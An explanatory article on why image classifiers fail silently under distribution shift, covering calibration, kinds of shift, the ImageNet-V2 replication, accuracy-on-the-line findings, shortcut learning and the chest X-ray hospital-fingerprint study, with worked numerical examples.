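# Silent failure of image classifiers under unlabelled distribution shift, and why it misleads people into trusting them

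## What does it mean for an image classifier to fail silently?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, for example "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which developers train on large collections of labelled pictures. A classifier fails silently when it returns wrong labels without crashing, printing a warning or otherwise marking them as wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) wrote in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that classifiers tend to fail when the data they are given differ from their training data, and that they often do so with high confidence.

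### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The classifier's network passes this list through many layers of arithmetic to produce a much shorter list, the *features*, which summarise the picture in whatever way helped to tell the training images apart. ViT-B/16, a widely used network, produces 768 features.

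Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, set out the remaining steps in standard notation. If φ(x) stands for the features of an image x, the last layer computes

z = Wφ(x) + b

where W and b are weights and offsets fixed during training. The result z contains one score per class, called a *logit*. Logits can take any value, including negative ones, so the *softmax* function converts them into shares that add up to 1:

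pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier of three animals computes logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The label is the class with the largest share, here cat. The *confidence* is that share, 93.6%, which researchers also call the maximum softmax probability.

The shares add up to 100% whatever the picture shows, so an ordinary classifier cannot output "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 also give 93.6% for cat, although all three are low. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) gave a network pictures of things outside its list of classes. It labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball, and a fish of an unlisted kind as a hammerhead shark. They found low confidence for only a small fraction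 of unknown images. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and recorded an average confidence of 91%.

### Source and target

Developers usually split their labelled images into three sets. They fit the weights on the *training set* and use the *validation set* to follow progress and avoid fitting the training images too closely. They hold back the *test set* until the end, to measure performance on images that played no part in training. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe this division in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They note that the images that arrive once the classifier is in use have no true labels, so its performance on them is hard or impossible to assess.

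The three sets normally come from one population of images, the *source domain*, such as the scans from two university hospitals over five years. The *target domain* is the population of images the classifier is used on. A test score measures performance on the source domain, and it applies to the target domain only if the two domains are alike in the respects that affect performance. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the domains in the images, the labels or the relation between images and labels.

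### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the true label, so it can't be computed without labels. One can still compute average confidence, which is the mean of the classifier's confidence scores over the images. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) start with this average as the simplest estimate of accuracy on unlabelled images, and warn that it tends to be too high.

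Agreement between confidence and accuracy is called *calibration*. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier has perfect calibration if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

where Y is the true label, Ŷ the predicted one and P̂ the confidence. In words, of 100 predictions with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The probability refers to a particular population of images. A classifier with good calibration in the source domain can therefore have poor calibration in the target domain without any change to its weights.

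Calibration also describes groups of predictions. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 predictions with 95% confidence, 50 of them are wrong and have the same score as the 950 correct ones. For this reason, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) treat calibration and the prevention of silent failures as separate problems in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*.

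AUROC is the usual measure of how well a score separates right predictions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% for random scores, 100% for a perfect ranking). Studies of diagnosis use AUROC to measure how well a score separates diseased images from healthy ones.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the image, Y its label, and Pₛ and Pₜ probabilities in the source and target domains. The probability that a given image and label occur together can be factored as P(Y|X)P(X) or as P(X|Y)P(Y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes between the domains. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews these kinds of shift.

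In *covariate shift* the mix of images changes, while the probability of each label given an image stays the same:

Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X), Pₛ(Y|X) = Pₜ(Y|X)

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates distribution shift with a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. The usual medical example is a new scanner, whose images may be grainier or have a different contrast. A classifier can mislabel these images if it relied on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicted the label only in the source domain.

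The scanner example fits the definition only roughly. Castro and colleagues give it a separate name, *acquisition shift*, because the patient's anatomy is the same but appears differently in the image. If a low-resolution scanner blurs small tumours out of sight, a clean-looking image becomes weaker evidence of health, so P(Y|X) changes too.

In *label shift* the classes become more or less frequent, while images within each class look as they did before:

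Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y), Pₛ(X|Y) = Pₜ(X|Y)

The standard case is a disease becoming rarer among the patients tested, which medical authors often call prevalence shift. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of diseased patients and clears 80% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, its accuracy is 85%, and 82% of its positive results are correct. In a screening programme where 5% have the disease, its accuracy is 80.5% and only 19% of its positive results are correct, even though neither group's scans look any different from those in the clinic. If the classifier instead recognised 80% of diseased patients and cleared 90% of healthy ones, its accuracy would rise from 85% to 89.5%. A shift therefore need not lower accuracy, but an accuracy figure applies only to one frequency of disease. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) adds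 that the common practice of choosing the top-scoring class is highly sensitive to such changes.

In *concept shift* the probability of a label given the same image changes:

Pₛ(Y|X) ≠ Pₜ(Y|X)

Label shift usually has this effect as well, since an ambiguous shadow is less likely to be a tumour where tumours are rare. The term "concept shift" is best kept for cases where the meaning of the label changes. For example, a guideline might raise the size at which a lung nodule counts as suspicious from 6 millimetres to 8. A classifier trained under the old guideline would still label a 7-millimetre nodule suspicious, which would now be wrong. Castro and colleagues mention hospitals within one international project that apply slightly different grading scales.

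The textbook chapter gives an extreme example of concept shift. Suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings tomorrow while the photographs stayed the same. A classifier's accuracy would drop from 95% to 5%, and no one could detect the change by studying the photographs alone.

Real deployments mix these cases. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, lists changed patient demographics, a new scanner and an updated disease definition as reasons for performance to decay. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in how the images look can alter a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

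A target domain can also contain things that belong to none of the classifier's classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tells apes from bears. It can still correctly label an ape of a breed missing from its training data, but it has no correct label for a meerkat or a house number.

### Two kinds of silence

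"Silent failure" refers in practice to two different events, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

In one sense, defined by Bungert and colleagues, a silent failure is a single wrong prediction with a high confidence score. Such errors matter in systems like those Shin and Kim describe, where software accepts a prediction automatically if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains so that a person can take over. If a wrong prediction reaches the threshold, the software accepts it without review. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish two defences, a more robust classifier that makes fewer errors and a better confidence score that catches the errors it still makes. Confident errors can occur even without distribution shift. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network that mislabelled about 5% of the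 test images, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 80%.

The other event is a fall in the accuracy of the whole system that nobody measures. Here the silence comes from missing labels, and labels go missing for several reasons:

- They are costly. Castro and colleagues point to the price of expert annotation and of the laboratory tests that confirm a diagnosis.
- They are late. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, puts the usual wait for sepsis labels at days to weeks. That figure concerns software that works from patient records, but an image classifier whose labels depend on chart review would face the same kind of delay.
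- Nobody ever makes them. Doctors send patients for biopsy only when a skin lesion looks suspicious, so a melanoma that passes for harmless may never get a laboratory result. A similar gap would open in radiology if software alone reported the chest X-rays it classed as normal. Radiologists would no longer read those images, and their audits of discrepancies would stop, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

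The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine learning systems, describes true labels as delayed, costly or unavailable in many production environments.

The two events can occur separately. Labels that arrive six months late will reveal a fall in accuracy, but too late to help patients whose images the classifier has already misclassified with high confidence. A classifier may also lose accuracy but give most of its new mistakes low confidence. Staff would then see many more uncertain cases, though they still could not tell how far accuracy had fallen.

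### An invented example

In this invented example, a company trains a classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven types. On 1,000 test images from the same source as its training data, accuracy is 92% and average confidence is 93%. A clinic with a different camera and different patients then buys the software and runs it on 1,000 of its own images. Average confidence is 90%, but accuracy is 71%. The clinic does not know this because it has no labels.

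| | Source test set | Target images | Can the operator at the second clinic see the target figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images processed | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Average confidence | 93% | 90% | Yes, if the software reports it |
| Accuracy | 92% | 71% | No |
| Wrong labels | 80 | 290 | No |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 1 point | 19 points | No |

The operator's screen shows a label and a confidence score for each photograph, the number of lesions of each type, and no error messages. The 92% accuracy figure comes from the company's brochure. An attentive operator might notice that average confidence has fallen by three points, but the screen would look the same if accuracy had also fallen by only three points, to 89%. Someone who read the confidence scores as true probabilities would expect about 100 wrong labels in the batch, but there are 290.

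The averages also limit how well low confidence could have identified the errors. Confidence over the 1,000 target images adds up to 900. Even if all 710 correct predictions had 100% confidence, the 290 wrong ones would have to share the remaining 190, an average of 65.5% each. In practice the correct predictions would have less than full confidence, so the wrong ones would average more. Many of the target errors must therefore have had fairly high confidence. The same calculation for the source images gives a minimum average of 12.5%, which is below the 14.3% that the top class among seven must have anyway, so the source errors could all have had low confidence.

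The operator also cannot tell which 290 photographs the software mislabelled, or whether the mistakes are spread evenly or are mostly melanomas labelled as harmless moles. The screen does not show whether the camera, the patients or a different convention for naming lesions caused the mistakes. If a dermatologist labelled 100 of the new photographs, chosen at random, about 29 of the software's answers would prove wrong, compared with the 8 the clinic expected from the brochure.

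## Why does a high benchmark score overstate performance in a new domain?

The 92% accuracy in the invented company's brochure was correct, but only for the company's own images. Real benchmark scores have the same limit, and researchers have measured how much accuracy drops on images from other sources.

### What a test score measures

Let S be a test set from a population D, and let A(S) and A(D) be a classifier's accuracy on each. Developers care about A(D) but cannot observe it, so they use A(S) as an estimate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out that nearly all evaluation in machine learning relies on this substitution. It works if S is a random sample from D and nobody used S to make choices about the classifier. The two accuracies then differ only by chance, and with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at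 most about one percentage point either side of A(S).

Enlarging the source test set, even to ten million images, would not reduce uncertainty about accuracy in the target domain.

### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and their shifted relatives

A *benchmark* is a public dataset with a fixed test set on which researchers compare classifiers. Much of the research on distribution shift starts from two of them. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. To study shift, they take classifiers trained on such collections and run them on other test sets:

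- ImageNet-C contains ImageNet validation images with synthetic damage such as noise, blur or fog. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered web photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50, a widely used network, got wrong.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.
- ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions, rooms and camera angles.
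- WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from new cameras.

Success on synthetic shifts does not reliably carry over to natural ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the WILDS benchmark showed substantial performance gaps remain on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

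### Rebuilding the test sets

All of these test sets differ from the originals on purpose. Recht and colleagues instead built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that were as similar to the originals as they could manage, then measured how well existing classifiers did on them.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers collected 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original photographs came from, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Paid students had labelled the original images, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new ones, following the same instructions.

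For ImageNet, they searched Flickr, as the original team had done, and kept only photographs uploaded in a similar period. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that belonged to a given class, whose name and definition were shown. At least ten workers judged each image. The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object. The grids also included some original validation images, so the researchers could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies within each original class. They then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The resulting set of 10,000 images is now known as ImageNet-V2.

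Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet, best on the original set | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
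| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Top-five accuracy is a looser measure that counts an answer as right if the true class is among the classifier's top five guesses. By this measure, the best ImageNet network fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress in the field.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write S′ for the new test set and D′ for the population it came from. Then

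A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The last bracket is the *generalisation gap*, which here comes only from random sampling error. With 10,000 images, that error is at most two percentage points, even at 99.99% confidence.

One possible reason for lower accuracy on new test images is the *adaptivity gap*. Researchers had tuned their networks against the same public test images for almost a decade, and some of the improvement might have been specific to those images. If so, later networks, which followed more rounds of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one, as the line relating new accuracy to original accuracy had a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. The team acknowledges that this does not rule out a form of overfitting that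 lowers every network's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

That leaves the middle bracket, the *distribution gap*. Despite all the care, the new images were slightly harder. The team showed how little it takes by drawing two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates:

| How the team chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
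| To match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet the networks' average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. The study's convolutional networks that improved on AlexNet span about the same range of accuracy. People seem to be less affected by changes in the images. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, average human accuracy was about the same on the original images and the new ones that the networks found hardest.

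### How much of the ImageNet drop came from the matching

The matched set had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original validation images (0.73 against 0.71), so the drop in accuracy of almost 12 points was puzzling. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to noise in those frequencies.

An example with coins shows the problem. Suppose you have one pile of trick coins that always land heads and another of fair coins. To find fair coins that match the trick ones, you flip each fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time. About one in a thousand passes. The coins you keep have the same record as the trick coins, but if you flip them again, about half the flips come up tails.

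The Flickr candidates were like the fair coins. Most had not yet passed any human check, so the pool held more doubtful images than ImageNet did, and a high score from ten workers was more often luck. In symbols, let s be an image's true selection frequency and ŝ the measured one. By Bayes' rule,

p(s | ŝ) = p(s) · p(ŝ | s) / p(ŝ)

The workers' noise, p(ŝ | s), is the same for both pools, but the distribution of true frequencies, p(s), differs, so the same measured frequency implies a lower true frequency for a Flickr image. In a toy model from Engstrom and colleagues, matching with ten workers per image gives a dataset that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the figures are 91% and 9%.

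The team then repeated the measurement with 40 new workers judging each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replication, whereas the replication had led by 2 points in the earlier measurement.

Correcting for this by reweighting the new images with the remeasured frequencies cut the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still noisy, so the team tried two further corrections. The *jackknife*, a standard way to estimate bias by leaving out one worker at a time, gave a gap of 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5. The slope between old and new accuracy also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01. Later networks may therefore not have gained more on the new images than on the old ones, though there is still no sign that they gained less.

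The correction changes the explanation of the drop, but PNASNet still mislabels 28% of those 10,000 photographs. If anything, the new explanation is worse news for users. A difference in clarity too small for a careful team to notice accounted for about 8 points of the drop, and outside a benchmark nobody screens incoming images for clarity.

### Accuracy on the line

Both studies found that the order of the classifiers barely changed. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far this regularity extends. They trained or collected more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and measured each on a source test set and a target test set. They plotted the pairs of accuracies after a *probit* transformation, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve.)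 On many shifts the points fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + v

Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*. The fit is measured by R², which is 1 when every point lies on the line. R² was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for a WILDS task in which classifiers train on satellite images taken from 2002 to 2013 and label images taken from 2016 to 2018. Training a classifier for longer, on more source images or with other settings usually moved it along the line rather than off it. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera traps, with an R² of 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for networks trained from scratch.

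Recht and colleagues had already sketched a simple model that produces such lines, though they do not offer it as the true explanation. Give each image a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier a skill s. Let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − τ). Averaged over all images, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Now compare two test sets with difficulties (μ₁, σ₁) and (μ₂, σ₂). Solving for s in one and inserting it in the other gives the line above, with

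u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

Harder target images make v negative. Both numbers depend only on the images, so all classifiers slide down together and keep their order.

How far they slide is another matter. The table shows three invented classifiers in two invented target domains, with u = 1 in both.

| | Source accuracy | Mild shift (v = −0.5) | Severe shift (v = −1.5) |
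|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 87% | 56% |
| Classifier B | 90% | 78% | 41% |
| Classifier C | 80% | 63% | 26% |

A hospital can use the source scores alone to pick A as the best of the three, but not to decide whether A is good enough to use, because 95% accuracy at the source is compatible with both 87% and 56% at the target. An R² of 0.99 means that the points lie close to some line, which may be far below the line where source and target accuracy are equal. Measuring u and v directly requires labelled target images, although a related pattern called agreement on the line sometimes makes it possible to estimate them without labels.

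### Where the line breaks

On some shifts, source accuracy doesn't even reliably rank classifiers by target accuracy. In Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, the task is to detect whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and the target images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging the results for each type of classifier over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Source scores would therefore be almost no help to a hospital choosing between two of these classifiers.

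Simple noise can also break the linear trend. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images lowered R² to 0.44, but R² was 0.93 when the noise varied together across neighbouring pixels and colours as it does in the images themselves. This fits the paper's theory, in which a line appears if the shift rescales the variation in the images without changing its pattern.

The correlation between source and target accuracy can even turn negative, so that classifiers with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this by combining wrong labels in the training data, which the classifier memorises, with *nuisance features*, properties of the image that have no bearing on the class.

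Their argument is easiest to follow for a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The relevant features don't predict a wrong label, so to fit one the classifier has to put some weight on irrelevant features. For example, it might put a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 irrelevant features. In the source domain their contributions roughly cancel, and a typical "yes" image has a total of 1.5. If each irrelevant feature shifts by 0.2 in the direction that lowers the total in the target domain, the total drops by 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, to −0.5, and the answer changes to "no". With only ten such features, the total would drop by 0.2, to 1.3, and the answer would still be "yes".

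Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version. Let k be the number of nuisance features in use, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ be the average harmful push per unit of weight, σ the spread of the shift and C the highest total of any "yes" image in the source domain. If C is at most kτγ, the chance that the shift flips a correct "yes" is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

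Γ grows with k. More training data can therefore do harm, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors it gives the classifier more wrong labels to memorise. In the team's simulations, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy whenever some labels were wrong.

The reversal also occurred in experiments on real images. One used handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, and another used more than 400 networks trained on satellite images whose region partly predicted the label. In both, higher source accuracy went with higher target accuracy when the labels were clean, and with lower target accuracy when many were wrong. The satellite experiment had a label noise rate of 50%, far more than careful annotation would produce, and a little noise in the digit labels did not reverse the trend. Stopping training before the network had memorised the wrong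 labels also kept the correlation positive. These experiments show that the correlation can reverse, but not how often it does in practice.

### Benchmarks that miss the failure

A benchmark can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut also works in the target domain. If cows stand on grass in both the source and the target images, a classifier that recognises grass will score well on both. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this problem to explain why few classifiers in these studies did well at the source and badly elsewhere, a pattern that has encouraged the view that shortcuts do little harm in practice. They derive conditions that a target domain must meet to expose reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading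 datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that those datasets cannot test for shortcuts. They propose building better datasets from natural interventions such as a pandemic, which changes many data collection practices at once.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. A classifier that relies on the tube can score well at any hospital whose images include treated patients, but miss the patients who still need a tube.

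A benchmark's average score can hide such failures even when the benchmark includes them. In a hypothetical target set of 1,000 images, 200 show patients with an unusual condition. An older classifier gets 80% of the ordinary images and 60% of the unusual ones right, or 76% overall. A newer one gets 95% of the ordinary images but only 40% of the unusual ones right, or 84% overall. The newer classifier's overall accuracy is 8 percentage points higher, even though its accuracy on the unusual images is 20 points lower.

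Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched real benchmarks for groups of this kind. They trained up to 4,200 classifiers per dataset and recorded which target images each one got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of those images, of a given size, on which classifiers with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. They checked each subset on classifiers not used in the search.

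For chest X-rays, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 target images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, it was 0.89 overall, but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images (about 16%). That subset included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the remaining images looked more like the training photographs, with animals in the centre of the frame in daylight. In PACS, a dataset of objects in several artistic styles, only a small subset showed a negative correlation.

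The procedure searches for subsets with negative correlations, so finding some is less surprising than it sounds. Two comparisons suggest that the subsets are more than a product of the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that classifiers most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. What the subsets have in common is less clear. In the X-rays, certain pleural conditions were more frequent in the subset than in the full set (68% against 61%), but most datasets lack the records needed for such a comparison. Salaudeen and colleagues also softened their claim before publication, from a preprint calling the positive correlation "often" an artifact of averaging to a conference abstract saying it "can be" one.

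### Shifts that come by degrees

Most shifted test sets treat a shift as present or absent, but shifts such as snow vary in severity. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary 14 weather and style shifts over five levels of severity. For each class and shift, they trained a small add-on to the generator that adjusts the severity gradually, so that the same object appears under deeper and deeper snow. They define a classifier's *failure point* for an image as the lowest severity at which it gives the wrong label.

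Among more than 40 ImageNet classifiers, the ranking changed with the type and severity of the shift. The most accurate classifier in light snow may not be the most accurate in heavy snow, and averaging over all severity levels hides this change. The test images were generated, and increasing the severity can distort an object until it no longer belongs to its class. In a hand-labelled sample, an automatic filter removed 88% of these distorted images but also 12% of the valid ones, so filtering introduces some error into the measured accuracies.

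### When the label is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the benchmark's labels are correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses two relabelings of ImageNet's validation images to count the original labels that name an object not in the picture. The share is 11.1% by the more recent relabeling and 15.7% by the older one, and the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. In CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of test labels are wrong, judged by a majority vote of about 50 people per image.

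If 11.1% of the test labels are wrong, measured accuracy can be off by up to 11.1 points. A classifier loses credit when it correctly identifies the object in a mislabelled image, and gains credit when it predicts the wrong label. Differences of one or two points between leading ImageNet classifiers are small by comparison.

Label errors are concentrated among the images that classifiers most often get wrong. Guo tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 validation images for which none of them predicted the given label. Of the images whose labels could be clearly judged right or wrong, 61% were mislabelled. By these figures, all 66 classifiers fail on about a fifth of all mislabelled images, but on fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the hard images a benchmark designer wants.

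Label errors matter for test sets built from images that classifiers got wrong. ImageNet-Hard collects images that one large model could not classify under any of 324 crops, and 32% of those that come from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the screening, and Guo puts its label error rate at 10%, no higher than ImageNet's own. A separate relabelling found that 67% of the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled, so some of the apparent failures on that replicated test set were also due to label errors. Correcting the labels need not change the overall results much, though. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, it changed the best classifier's accuracy by one point and moved classifiers in the top ten by at most two places.

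## What do classifiers learn that stops working in a new domain?

Classifiers lose some accuracy on new images because of label errors and harder photographs, but they can lose much more if they relied on a shortcut that works only in the source domain. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers also call relying on such shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.

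### How training produces a shortcut

In this invented example, a factory trains a classifier to tell photographs of two kinds of pill apart. Most A pills are round and most B pills are oval, but some lie at an angle that hides the outline. Classifying by shape is therefore correct for 85% of photographs, in this factory and in any other. Classifying by colour is correct for 95% in this factory, because A pills are usually white and B pills are usually yellow. A second factory usually makes A pills yellow and B pills white, so the same colour rule is correct for only 10% of its photographs.

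Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a penalty, usually −ln p for each image, where p is the share that the softmax function gives to the true label. The penalty is 0.05 if that share is 95% and 3.0 if it is 5%. It does not depend on why a feature goes with a label. The table assumes that shape and colour mislead independently of each other and that the classifier is perfectly calibrated at the first factory.

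| Features the classifier uses | Average penalty, first factory | Accuracy, first factory | Accuracy, second factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.42 | 85% | 85% |
| Colour | 0.20 | 95% | 10% |
| Both, weighted as well as possible for the first factory | 0.14 | 95% | 10% |

Training therefore favours colour. Adding shape lowers the penalty further but doesn't change any of the labels the classifier assigns. When shape and colour disagree at the first factory, colour is right 77% of the time, so the best classifier for that factory always follows colour. At the second factory, they disagree in 78% of photographs, and colour is almost always wrong in those cases. The classifier's average confidence there would still be 82%.

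A held-out test set does not reveal the problem, because its photographs come from the same production line as the training photographs and have the same colours. The colour classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and the shape classifier labels 850. A developer who chooses the colour classifier for its higher score will get 100 correct labels on the next 1,000 photographs from the second factory, where the shape classifier would have given 850.

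Real networks rely most on shortcuts that are easy to compute, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Delzer and Bender demonstrated it with artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The label depended on the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the training images. Their network learned to ignore the square almost completely, scoring 97.5% on validation images with the same pattern and 51.1% on test images in which the background gave no information about the label. Accuracy fell less when the task was to spot blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender, which is harder to compute from a photograph than background brightness. That network scored 92% in validation and 72.7% on average over the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

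### Pneumonia and the hospital's fingerprint

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested each on patients it had not been trained on. The table gives each model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks images with pneumonia above images without it.

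| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7% | 80.2% | 86.2% | 75.6% |
| Both | 73.3% | 80.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

The network trained on both sources scored 93.1% on the pooled test set, but only 73.3% and 80.5% on the two parts of that set. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's images (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). If you draw one image with pneumonia and one without from the pooled data, about 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. The network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that ranked patients only by hospital, and it scored 86.1%.

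A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and its appearance varies between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

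To test whether networks exploit such differences, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
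| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

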